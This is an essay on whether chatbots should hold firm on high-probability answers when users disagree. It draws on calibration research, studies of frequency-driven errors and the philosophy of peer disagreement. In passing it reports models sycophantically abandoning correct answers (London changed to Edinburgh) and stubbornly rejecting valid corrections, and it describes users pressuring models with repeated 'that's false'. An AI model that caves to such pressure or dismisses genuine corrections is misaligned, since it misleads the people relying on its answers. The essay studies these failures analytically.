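# Should AI models hold firm on high-probability answers? Protection against manipulation and the risk of entrenching majority error

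## The rule, and the four situations it must handle

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them about capitals, tax deadlines and drug doses. When a person disagrees with an answer, the model must keep it or change it, often with no outside check on who is right. Under one proposal, likelihood-grounded steadfastness, the higher the probability the model gives its own answer, the firmer it should be when someone disagrees. The model can produce this probability in any case, but the merits of the proposal depend heavily on what the probability measures.

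### From token probabilities to an answer probability

Models split text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and work from a fixed list of them, usually some tens of thousands long. At each step the model gives every token on the list a score. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The probability of a whole answer is then a product. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, write it as

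$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens before it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Iceland and the model writes "Reykjavik" as three tokens, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. The answer probability is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.84.

Long answers score low under this formula because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Researchers therefore often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities (here the cube root of the product), which is about 0.94 for the same three tokens. Another method is to ask the model the question many times, with some randomness switched on, and count how often it gives the same answer. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) drew 32 answers per question to find out which facts a model could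 reliably recall. If 27 of 32 answers named Reykjavik, the result would be about 0.84, the same as the plain product. A rule that tells the model to stand firm above 0.90 would therefore apply to "Reykjavik" under the geometric mean but not under the plain product.

A model also splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Reykjavík" with its accent, "It's Reykjavik" and "the city of Reykjavik". *Surface Form Competition* (2021) points out that the probability of a string is therefore not the probability of the idea it expresses. The text before the answer matters too. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given and measured the token probabilities of those same answers after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced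 the answers, which asked for a best guess and a confidence figure. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, Ma and colleagues note, the final tokens can be highly probable given that reasoning even when the reasoning is wrong. So "high answer probability" means little until someone specifies how to compute it and after which text.

### The words, the truth and the sources

Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. If a model gives 1,000 answers a probability of 0.84 each, and about 840 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. But calibration doesn't show which answers are the 160 or so wrong ones, so a model following a rule based on probability alone would defend them as firmly as the rest.

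Training rewards a model for predicting the next token of its training text, so the model learns to calibrate its probabilities to the event "this token comes next". In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses that this entails nothing about whether a statement is true, because high probability means "typical, not correct". In his account, post-training, the later stage that shapes the model into an assistant, tends to make this problem worse by concentrating probability on preferred responses without a matching gain in accuracy.

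People who argue about the rule can easily confuse the probability of the words with the probability that the answer is true. The product above gives only the first. The second can't be read off the softmax, so one has to estimate it from a record of right and wrong answers. Ma and colleagues did this for mathematics problems by fitting a curve from token probabilities to actual accuracy, often with as few as 50 marked examples. The curves did not always carry over to other problem sets or other models, so a probability of 0.84 on school arithmetic may mean a quite different chance of being right than 0.84 on drug doses.

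The remaining quantity is the share of sources that state the answer. Frequent statements tend to gain probability in training, but the share is a count of documents and can differ from both of the other quantities. Nine web pages that copy one mistaken entry raise the share without adding evidence. Conversely, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model fitted to text will produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. They asked one model for Kalai's own birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. The rule would do no harm in that case, because an answer that changes on every try has a low answer probability, but errors that are the same each time are a problem.

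### Holding firm, giving way, and the rule itself

Sycophancy commonly means giving way to please the user. The usual explanation is that models learn from human ratings, and raters like agreement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that it is mainly about pleasing the user. When they told four leading models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer, the user's false claim swayed the models about as much as before. They define a model as factually sycophantic when it gives a user's claim more weight than the evidence behind it warrants. They judge this by the evidence available at the time, so a model that drops a right answer because of good but misleading evidence is not sycophantic. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) measures the opposite fault, scoring a model as stubborn when it keeps its original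 answer despite a passage that supports a different one.

Philosophers call the two responses conciliation, which means moving one's answer or confidence toward the person who disagrees, and steadfastness, which means keeping one's answer after learning of the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) illustrates conciliation with two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45 each. Most people feel that both should lose a good deal of confidence. Jennifer Lackey replies with the example of a colleague who announces over coffee that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. Hardly anyone feels a need to adjust their belief in this case. Lackey's "Justificationist View" attributes the difference to how well justified the belief was before the disagreement came up. This view is the closest precedent for the rule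 for language models, which uses probability instead of justification. Philosophers have not settled the debate. Conciliation has drawn severe criticism, but Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* still defends it.

For a model, the rule goes as follows. Let $p$ be the answer probability before the user objects, and $s$ the strength of the evidence that the user then brings. The model changes its answer only if

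$$s > t(p),$$

where the threshold $t$ rises with $p$. In words, the higher the answer probability, the stronger the evidence it takes to change the answer.

The formula doesn't specify how steeply the threshold should rise with $p$ or how to measure $s$. If the threshold hardly rises, the rule has almost no effect, and if it rises too sharply as $p$ nears 1, the model in effect ignores new evidence. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) recommends estimating the credibility of incoming evidence separately from confidence in the current answer, and $p$ can at best provide the confidence estimate.

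Methods similar to the rule already exist. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 method called Confidence Matters, which keeps answers when confidence is high and re-checks them when it is low. Zhou and colleagues built a system for cases where a supplied passage contradicts the model. One agent defends the passage, another argues against it without having seen it, and a judge decides whether it is reliable. If the judge accepts the passage, the system follows it. If the judge rejects it, the system gives its own answer if that answer has a probability of at least 0.90, and otherwise declines to answer. This design is milder than the rule because the system follows an accepted passage however probable its own answer is. It also deals with documents, whereas users often give no evidence for their remarks.

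### Four situations

When a user disagrees, the model may be right or wrong, and so may the user.

| | The user is right | The user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | The model puts the boiling point of water at 100 degrees. The user objects that it is 212, and means Fahrenheit. | The model names London as the capital of the UK. The user replies that this is completely false. |
| The model is wrong | The model gives the bus fare that a town charged for years. The user drives the bus and says the fare went up on Monday. | The model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The user says it is Melbourne. (It is Canberra.) |

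Holding firm makes little difference in the boiling-point and Australia situations, which lie on one diagonal of the table. In the boiling-point situation, the two answers agree, and a good reply points out that they use different units. In the Australia situation, both answers are wrong, so the user is left with Sydney if the model holds and Melbourne if it yields. Only looking up the answer helps. Both situations require the user to propose an answer. One of the challenges in *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) is just "You are wrong!", which is true exactly when the model's answer is false. It can therefore only produce the London situation or the bus-fare situation.

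Defenders of the rule have failures like the London exchange in mind, while critics are thinking of cases like the bus driver. The London exchange comes from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), where the model apologises and changes the capital from London to Edinburgh in its answer. Saadat and Nemzer want a model to hold firm when it is right and be open to correction when it is wrong. That is a sound goal, but a model cannot follow it as an instruction, because doing so would require already knowing whether its answer was right. The model has only a high $p$ and an unsupported objection to go on. These can look the same in both conversations, so a rule that uses nothing else has to treat the two alike. Existing models vary widely in how they respond to corrections. Among the ten that Nee and colleagues compared, one seldom abandoned a right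 answer but also accepted few right corrections, and another followed every explicit suggestion, good or bad.

One argument for the rule is that anyone can type "that's false", and someone who wants a false statement out of a model can type it twenty times. Saadat and Nemzer warn that such prodding could push a model off correct facts. The model can rarely check who is typing, but it has its own answer probability, which is a useful sign of correctness on well-documented facts. In the five models that Zhou and colleagues examined, more than 88% of the answers with a probability of at least 0.90 belonged to questions that the model got right in at least 85% of repeated tries. Another argument comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Thomas Kelly's example of someone who has ample evidence that the Holocaust happened and meets a person who denies it. If she had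 to set that evidence aside when deciding how seriously to take him, she would have little reason to discount his view and would have to move a long way toward it. A model that talks to millions of strangers would constantly be in her position. The rule also lets people who are right persuade the model, since an expert who meets resistance can provide a reference or show the calculation. The few minutes this takes are a much smaller harm than a patient may suffer after talking a model into confirming a wrong dose.

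The case against the rule begins with Aboulalaâ's account of the model's probability as a measure of agreement with the training text. On that account, the rule sets the highest threshold where the text is most uniform, whether because the matter is settled, because the writers all copied one mistake, or because they wrote before the facts changed. A user who is right when the text is wrong holds, almost by definition, a view to which the model gives little probability, so the rule demands the most evidence from the people whose corrections are most valuable. Some of them, like the bus driver, know the fact at first hand but have no document to show. David Christensen's lottery example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why a high starting probability does not justify dismissing them. The odds against a ticket are a million to one, yet when its holder checks the numbers and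 says she has won, it would be unreasonable to dismiss her claim. The rule is also circular, because it uses the model's confidence in the disputed answer as a reason to discount the user who disputes it. Conciliationists reject this reasoning in disagreements between people and require reasons independent of the dispute. Firmness may not be as selective as defenders want, either. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 yielded to users far less than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but was also far slower to accept suggestions from credible sources. A model that wrongly stands firm can also reject the same correction from everyone who offers it, while a person who does so misleads only the people in the room.

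## What a high answer probability says about the sources behind it

The case against the rule of holding firm on high-probability answers rests on the idea that a model's probability for an answer mostly measures how well the answer agrees with its training text. There is a simple reason to expect this, and decent evidence that it is roughly true for facts about people, places and films. The rule could still be a good one, because agreement among texts can be excellent evidence, depending on why they agree.

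### From document counts to probabilities

Suppose ten pages in the training text state a town's bus fare in the same words, and nine of them give it as $2 and one as $3. For each page, the training procedure charges the model a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the fare on that page. If the model gives $2 a probability of $p$ and $3 the rest, the total penalty is

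$$L(p) = -9\ln p - \ln(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $9/p = 1/(1-p)$, so the penalty is lowest at $p = 0.9$, the share of pages that say $2. Higher confidence raises the penalty, from 3.25 at 0.9 to 4.70 at 0.99. Training adjusts the model to lower this penalty, and the formula does not include the fare that passengers actually pay. The procedure rewards the majority view, meaning the view stated most often in the available text, whoever holds it.

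In real training, a model is seldom trained on ten identical sentences, so its estimate for one town's fare also draws on pages about other towns' fares and pages that mention the town near a price. Developers also change how much each page counts. They filter out text they consider poor, delete duplicates and often repeat text they trust several times, so an encyclopedia article can outweigh many forum posts. Post-training then changes the probabilities again. If the human raters or automatic graders check facts, it can make true answers more probable, but if they reward a confident tone, it may only make the already likely answers more likely.

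An answer's probability depends least on its sources when the model reasons its way to the answer. Probably no page states that 4,718 × 8,353 is 39,409,454, yet a model that works through the multiplication can give that answer a probability close to 1. That probability then depends on how reliably the model multiplies, not on how many people have published the result.

Researchers have mostly measured the link between an answer's probability and the sources behind it using short factual questions that a model answers without reasoning step by step. They have also mostly studied small models, because the companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their training text.

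### Frequent facts and popular mistakes

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed one open model, OLMo-7B, through its initial training on text and tested it on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. To estimate how often the training text contained a fact, they counted the documents that mention both halves of it, such as France and Paris. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens and 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion, the last checkpoint they examined. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight line. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

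It is harder to predict whether the model will get a single fact right. When Liu and colleagues tried to do so from the count alone, they were correct 82% of the time in English but only 60% in Spanish. In Catalan, the model correctly answered 384 questions about facts that were too rare, by that count, for it to be expected to know. They trace most such cases to English text, from which the model had carried the fact over. So a high probability in one language can reflect what people have written in another.

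Wrong answers matter more for the rule than the right answers discussed so far. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied models' wrong answers in *Popular but Wrong*. They compiled about 26,000 questions asking who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born, and tested up to six post-trained models on them. They measured the popularity of a person or city by its links to Wikipedia pages in different languages. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, its answer was more popular than the right one in about 40 to 70% of cases, depending on the subject. This tendency was strongest for basketball, where the model was least accurate. The median wrong city had 186 links and the median right one 75, and the model kept giving the same few cities. For films, by contrast, the median was 5 links for the wrong directors and 21 for the right ones. Models seem to favor popular answers most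 when they have the least other information to use.

Confidence was correlated with a slightly different measure, the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both the answer and the subject of the question. Among GPT-3.5's wrong answers, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after controlling for the popularity of the subject and of the answer. A film's producer, who appears in many of the same documents as the film, is therefore likely to get a higher probability as a wrong answer to "who directed it?" than someone unconnected with the film. For birthplaces the correlation was only 0.04, perhaps because few documents mention a player and a city together. The other five models showed weaker correlations for films and songs, between 0.14 and 0.46, and the correlations did not weaken across three versions of one model with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Wikipedia counts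 stand in for training text that the researchers could not see, and the correlations don't establish that popularity causes the confidence.

Wrong answers had an average probability of 0.765. Ni and colleagues averaged the token probabilities, which gives higher figures than multiplying them. Rescaling the probabilities against marked examples lowered the average for wrong answers to about 0.3 but did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. The document count alone classified 88% of film answers correctly, compared with 82% for the probability alone and 90% for the two together. So the amount of text linking an answer to the particular subject is a sign of correctness, at least for films and songs, and the answer probability reflects only part of that information.

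However, Ni and colleagues took their correct answers from Wikidata, a public database that relies heavily on Wikipedia, and then counted documents in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia names the wrong director, a test like this may well mark the mistake as correct. It can show that a model's answers match the reference text, but it can hardly detect the errors that worry critics of the rule, which are errors in the reference text itself.

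A model's internal workings might still reveal its mistakes. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this on 12,293 questions, also from Wikidata. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about Obama and Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. For the little-known Brenda Johnston, it may just guess "Portland". To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the path by which the person's name influences the answer and measured how much the model's output changed. They classed an error as driven by association if the output changed more than it did on average for right answers.

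Cheang and colleagues then tried existing methods of detecting errors from a model's internal signals. Such a detector is usually scored by how often it rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3, the detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 for loose guesses like "Portland" but only 0.48 to 0.69 for association errors like "Chicago". Training the model to decline to answer worked for 82% of the guesses but only 33% of the association errors. They conclude that the internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether the answer is true. The model computes its answer probability from those same states, so there is little reason to expect the probability to be much better at revealing association errors.

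Association errors are also concentrated among well-known subjects. In the most popular of three groups, 52% of the answers were right, 14% were association errors and 34% were loose guesses. Excluding the guesses, which detectors mostly catch, about one in five answers is wrong. A rule based on probability can handle questions about an obscure person's birthday, but it is much less useful for a famous person's birthplace when the person's name is associated with another city.

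### Facts that resist correction

Frequency also affects how easily a model recalls an answer. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia after marking where the text refers to each person, place or thing, including indirect mentions such as "the team". This let them count the passages that linked any two of these. The count predicted a model's accuracy better than Wikipedia page views, a measure researchers had commonly used. But during training the largest model forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer.

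Gottesman and colleagues tested resistance by putting a false statement before a question that the model had answered correctly at some point in training. For example, they checked whether it would continue "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" with "Rome". At the first checkpoint, the model gave the false answer 58 to 78% of the time. After roughly one pass through the training text, it had become resistant when the subject and original answer had appeared together in at least 100 training steps, but it accepted the false statement more readily when they had appeared together in ten or fewer. Facts were also easier to change if the model's answers had wavered during training.

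Defenders of the rule can fairly point out that every statement in this experiment was false, so resisting was always the right response. But the resistance grew with the number of passages, and models would presumably also resist a true correction to a much-repeated mistake. The largest of these models had one billion parameters and no post-training, so a modern chatbot may behave differently. If chatbots do show the same pattern, the rule would make them hold more firmly to the answers they already resist correcting most.

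### When more sources mean more evidence

For short factual questions, a high probability often means that many passages connect the question with the answer. Philosophers have long asked how much weight such agreement deserves, usually in the case of a layperson choosing between experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether the layperson should side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers give an outsider no more reason to believe the guru than one would. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four merely passed it on.

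Goldman backs this up with probability theory. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Let $H$ be the claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for a first and a second person believing it. Then

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

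The last fraction is the second person's whole contribution to the evidence. For a blind follower, both of its probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the evidence doesn't change. The same is true of someone who goes along with the guru 40% of the time, whether or not the guru is right, because 0.4/0.4 is also 1. The second person's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. This could be because he looked for himself, or because he went through the first person's reasons and was ready to reject them.

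In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines that you are cheating in a logic exam and can see the answers of Beth and Chad, who each get five questions in six right. Beth's answer alone gives odds of 5 to 1 that it is correct, or a confidence of about 0.83. If Chad copied it, your confidence should stay at 0.83. If he worked alone and got the same answer, the odds become 25 to 1, or about 0.96. Barnett also considers a case in which Chad copies Beth but catches half of her mistakes. He is then certain to agree with her when she is right and has a 0.5 probability of agreeing when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds to 10 to 1, or about 0.91.

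Some philosophers dispute the general principle that a fully dependent opinion adds nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle always holds and objects to an assumption in the formal argument. Jennifer Lackey's objection, as Barnett reports it, concerns someone who adopts a belief from an equally competent person. If he has thought critically about the belief or its source, his agreement is worth something. If he has merely parroted it, he was not an equally competent judge, and his incompetence is enough to explain why his agreement is worthless. Lackey also holds that opinions which depend only partly on a common source can each add support. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, give the example of two experts who each read the same new book and accept its claim. A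 listener who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears from a single expert.

In Bayesian terms, Lackey's critical follower makes the last fraction greater than 1, because a person who checks is less likely to go along with a mistake. Her parrot leaves it at 1. Goldman's formula therefore matches Lackey's judgment in both cases, and much of the dispute is over whether dependence is the right explanation. Barnett has a good counterexample. In it, millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the way they strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that none of them ever misapplies. If one of them says that a chicken is male, you should be 90% confident, and you should be no more confident if a million say so. Nobody copied or was incompetent, so neither half of Lackey's dilemma explains why the extra opinions add nothing. Barnett's own test is whether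 you could have predicted the later opinions from the first.

The chicken case matters for training text because it covers honest reliance on a shared source as well as plagiarism. If a thousand writers separately consult the same almanac, a misprint in it will reach all thousand pages. The training formula counts nine pages as nine whether nine people rode the bus or one did and the other eight looked it up on her page. Deleting duplicates removes exact copies but not paraphrases. Lackey's point still has some force, since many of these writers will have checked something, but a count of pages does not distinguish an editor who phoned the bus company from one who pasted in the figure.

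Weatherson (2021) argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that two experts' opinions alone do not settle what a listener should believe, because the listener also needs a view of how the experts are related. For cases where this is unknown, the philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts' opinions as unconnected until they have evidence to the contrary, and could then simply count them. Goldman replied that this default is unsafe because people in the same field very often share an influence, directly or indirectly. Goldman's caution looks like the better starting point for text on the web, which is very easy to copy.

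Goldman's argument also explains how a smaller group can deserve more trust. If creationists came to outnumber evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a layperson to switch sides, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders. The majority view would then differ from the expert consensus, which is the view most qualified people hold after examining the evidence. A model trained on the raw text would lean toward the majority view.

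### How many independent sources?

A rough formula turns a number of dependent sources into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of sources and $r$ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong together. The formula comes from the statistics of averages. Averaging $N$ independent measurements cuts the variance to $1/N$ of a single measurement's. If the errors are correlated, the variance falls only to $(1+(N-1)r)/N$ of a single measurement's, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent measurements that would give the same variance.

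For 1,000 sources with $r = 0.3$, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, so the sources count as about 3.3 independent ones. Ten sources with the same correlation count as 2.7, and a million would still count as only 3.3, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$. Even with $r = 0.01$, the thousand sources count as only about 91. A low effective count can still be strong evidence if the sources are good. Three independent students like Beth who give the same answer make the odds 125 to 1.

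In a study of how models revise their answers, Nee and colleagues used the formula to estimate how much a second opinion from another model adds. On 555 multiple-choice questions, the errors of seven models from five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral) had an average correlation of 0.285, so the seven were equivalent to 7/(1 + 6 × 0.285), or 2.58, independent models. The best model alone got 95.3% of the questions right and a vote among the seven got 88.6%, although at least one model had the right answer 99.8% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these seven, and their correlation may differ. Still, agreement among three chatbots gives a user less evidence than agreement among three independent sources would.

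Nee and colleagues call the formula a heuristic, and the average correlation it uses can hide large differences between sources. Suppose that 550 of 1,000 pages copy one original and the other 450 are independent. The average correlation is about 0.3, so the formula again gives 3.3. Yet anyone who could spot the copies and count them once would have 451 independent sources. The figure is low because it measures how informative a raw count is when one large block of copies can swing it. It doesn't measure how reliable the sources are, and nobody has measured $r$ for the pages behind a typical answer.

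### Where a high probability is good evidence

A high probability deserves trust when the passages behind it are about the fact in question and people would have written something different had the fact been different. London as the capital of the UK meets both conditions. Diplomats, journalists and travellers all deal with the city for their own purposes, and a text that named Edinburgh as the capital would soon cause trouble for someone. The boiling point of water is similar, because laboratories keep measuring it. On such questions, a model has good reason to keep its answer when someone says only "that's false".

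The first condition often fails for lesser-known facts about well-known people, as with Obama and Chicago, and for obscure subjects where a model falls back on a famous name. The second fails when all the sources repeat a single origin. A statistic from one press release may appear on thousands of pages, as may a quotation falsely attributed to Einstein. Nearly all of those pages would exist whether or not the claim was true, so the effective count stays close to 1 even when the probability is high. The bus fare example fails for a different reason. The pages listing the old fare were correct when people wrote them, but they would read the same whether or not the fare went up on Monday.

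An answer that a model works out for itself needs a different check, based on the model's record on similar problems. Some agreement is also stronger evidence than the formula suggests. Barnett points out that agreement between two reliable people who tend to disagree is stronger evidence than agreement between two independent ones. If a drug's manufacturer and its fiercest critics give the same maximum dose, that is a very good reason to believe it. You couldn't tell from the answer probability that the agreement was this strong, since the probability could be just as high if the critics had copied the figure from the label.

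## How far a user's disagreement should move the answer

Even when a high answer probability is good evidence that the answer is right, it isn't enough to determine how much weight a user's objection deserves. A model also needs some idea of how likely this user would be to object if the model were right. Bayes' rule combines the two, so it provides a standard for judging any rule about when to hold firm or give way.

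### The standard

Suppose a model puts a town's bus fare at $2 and a user replies that it is $3. Let $M$ mean that the model's answer is right, $U$ that the user's is, and $E$ that the user makes this objection. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer after the objection:

$$P(M \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(E)}, \qquad P(U \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(E)}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $P(E)$, the overall chance of hearing such an objection, which would be hard to estimate. The result is

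$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(U \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(U)} \times \frac{1}{R}, \qquad \text{where } R = \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid M)}.$$

The left side is the odds on the model's answer after the objection, and $P(M)/P(U)$ is the odds before it. $R$ is the likelihood ratio of the objection in favour of the user's answer.

Say the model's answer has a 0.95 chance of being right and the fare must be either $2 or $3. The odds are then 19 to 1. Three people might object, with chances invented here for illustration:

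| Who objects | Chance of saying "$3" if the fare is $3 | Chance of saying "$3" if the fare is $2 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary passenger | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 83% |
| A specialist: the route's driver | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 | 28% |
| A fabricator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 95% |

For the passenger, the odds fall to 19/4, or 4.75 to 1, so the model should keep its answer but sound less sure of it. For the driver, they fall to 0.38 to 1, and the model should switch. The fabricator would say "$3" whatever the fare was, so his objection doesn't change the odds, however often he repeats it.

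If wrongly holding and wrongly yielding are equally bad, the model should switch whenever $R$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its chance of being right. That threshold is 4 at a probability of 0.80, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. Likelihood-grounded steadfastness left open how to measure the strength of the user's evidence and how steeply the threshold should rise, and Bayes' rule answers both questions. The threshold should rise with $p$, as defenders of the rule say, and very steeply near 1. But the answer probability gives only the odds before the objection, and it is the same 0.95 whether the driver or the fabricator is typing. Never switching at 0.95 makes sense only if no user's objection has a ratio above 19.

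The first factor also needs care, because $p$ has to be the chance that the answer is right, which can differ from its token probability. If answers with a token probability of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, the odds start at 4 to 1, and the ordinary passenger's disagreement is enough to make them even.

A model usually can't tell a real driver from someone pretending to be one. Suppose nine in ten people who say they drive the route really do, and the tenth is making it up. The chance of hearing "$3" from such a person is 0.50 if the fare is $3, and 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.059 if it is $2. The ratio of the two drops from 50 to about 8.5, which raises the model's chance of being right after the objection from 28% to 69%. So a small share of fabricators can justify holding firm against people who are mostly genuine experts. I think this is a better argument for firmness than the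 answer probability, though it is also a reason to ask for evidence that a fabricator would struggle to supply, such as a link to the bus company's notice.

### When being sure is a reason to stand firm

Philosophers have long argued over whether being very sure of an answer is itself a reason to discount the people who reject it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, starts with two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get shares of $43 and $45. If their track records are equally good, each should treat the two answers as about equally likely. He then changes the example so that the friend announces a share of $450, which is more than the whole bill, and here it seems fine to stick with $43.

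Christensen rejects the obvious explanation, that you were already extremely sure your share was not $450. In the ordinary case you might also be very sure, having been right 99% of the time, and your friend's equal record still cancels your advantage. His lottery example makes the same point at much longer odds. A friend says that her million-to-one ticket has won. Both of you have checked it by adding its three numbers and comparing the total with the winning number, and you found no match.

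Her word can offset even such long odds. Suppose, as rough figures, that each of you gets one sum in a hundred wrong, and that a wrong total has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the winning number. Your own check raises the odds against the ticket from a million to one to about a hundred million to one. But someone with a losing ticket would mistakenly arrive at the winning number only about once in a hundred million times, so her announcement has a likelihood ratio of about a hundred million, and the odds end up roughly even. This result depends heavily on Christensen's added condition that you can discount the possibility of a joke. If people with losing tickets pretend to have won even once in a thousand times, the ratio falls to about a thousand and you should still be almost certain that she lost.

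According to Christensen, the $450 case differs in the kind of reasoning behind each answer. You have checked that a share can't exceed the total, which is much harder to get wrong than mental arithmetic, and your friend evidently hasn't.

Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, gives confidence a more direct role. On her account, the force of a disagreement depends on both how well justified your belief was and what you know about your own situation. For instance, you may know that you are not exhausted or on medication, but you seldom know this as well about the other person. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, notes that Lackey's examples of secure beliefs are ordinary, such as the location of a restaurant where someone has eaten for 15 years. If a colleague disputes the location, the most likely explanation is that something is wrong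 with the colleague.

Christensen agrees that people may stand firm in cases like this but thinks they must justify doing so without assuming that they are right. In a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, he states a principle he calls Independence: when you judge how much another person's opinion is worth, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion on the disputed question. Otherwise anyone could dismiss a roomful of experts by reasoning that the disputed claim is true, so the experts who deny it must be wrong.

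Christensen's hardest test is a restaurant bill that you work out on paper, check, and then work out again several ways on a calculator, always getting $43. Your friend appears to do the same things and gets $45. Most people would remain almost as confident in $43. Lackey uses cases like this to argue against Independence, since your only reason to suspect your friend seems to be that her answer is wrong. Christensen replies that you have another reason, because two people who use such a reliable method on the same bill will almost never sincerely report different answers. Something strange has happened, and perhaps one of you is lying, joking or only pretending to calculate. You can rule out most of these explanations for yourself but not for her. You could have reasoned this way before the bill arrived, without knowing either answer, so the reasoning doesn't beg the question.

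Christensen reports Thomas Kelly's objection that Independence throws away evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a confidence of 0.2 in some claim. One person correctly arrives at 0.2, an equally able person arrives at 0.8, and both move to 0.5. It seems odd that the person who reasoned well should have to move as far as the one who made a mistake. Christensen answers that the person who made the mistake still has the original evidence as a separate reason to move further. The odds formula also helps answer the objection, because the original evidence stays in the first factor and Independence can be read as a restriction on how one estimates the second.

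However, confidence alone does not settle how far an answer should move. *Confidence, Evidence, and Disagreement* (Vavova, 2013) gives two counterexamples. In the first, two people who are superb at arithmetic get $43 and $44, and both should become less confident even though their confidence was well founded. In the second, someone who is bad at arithmetic and nervous about tipping gets $43, and a friend says $385. She has little confidence in $43, but she can reasonably ignore $385 because her friend is more likely to be joking or drunk than right.

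Besong's objection to Lackey concerns the reasons the other person gives for disagreeing. Keith sees a man he recognises as his student Tom steal a library book, calls out Tom's name and watches the man run. A colleague then tells him that Tom had planned to be thousands of miles away that day and has an identical twin. On the most straightforward reading of Lackey's view, Keith could ignore the news about the twin, because he was justifiably confident and knows more about his own state of mind than about his colleague's. That is surely wrong. Keith's evidence was good, but he would have had nearly all of it even if the thief had been the twin.

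### Can a token probability stand in for justified confidence?

A raw token probability can be high only because two names often appear together, as Obama and Chicago do, so it is not justified confidence in Lackey's sense.

The charge that the rule is circular has much less force against a probability that developers have found to be well calibrated on similar questions. That record is a fact about the method, much like a calculator's reliability, and the developers could have compiled it before anyone asked about the bus fare. A model can therefore use it without assuming in advance that the user is wrong.

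But a track record does not give the model Christensen's reason to suspect the other person. His reasoning works because both friends are looking at the same bill, and careful calculations from the same figures rarely differ. The bus driver has seen the new fare notice, while the model has only old web pages. Both can be highly reliable on the evidence they have and still disagree, so their disagreement is no sign that anything is wrong with the driver.

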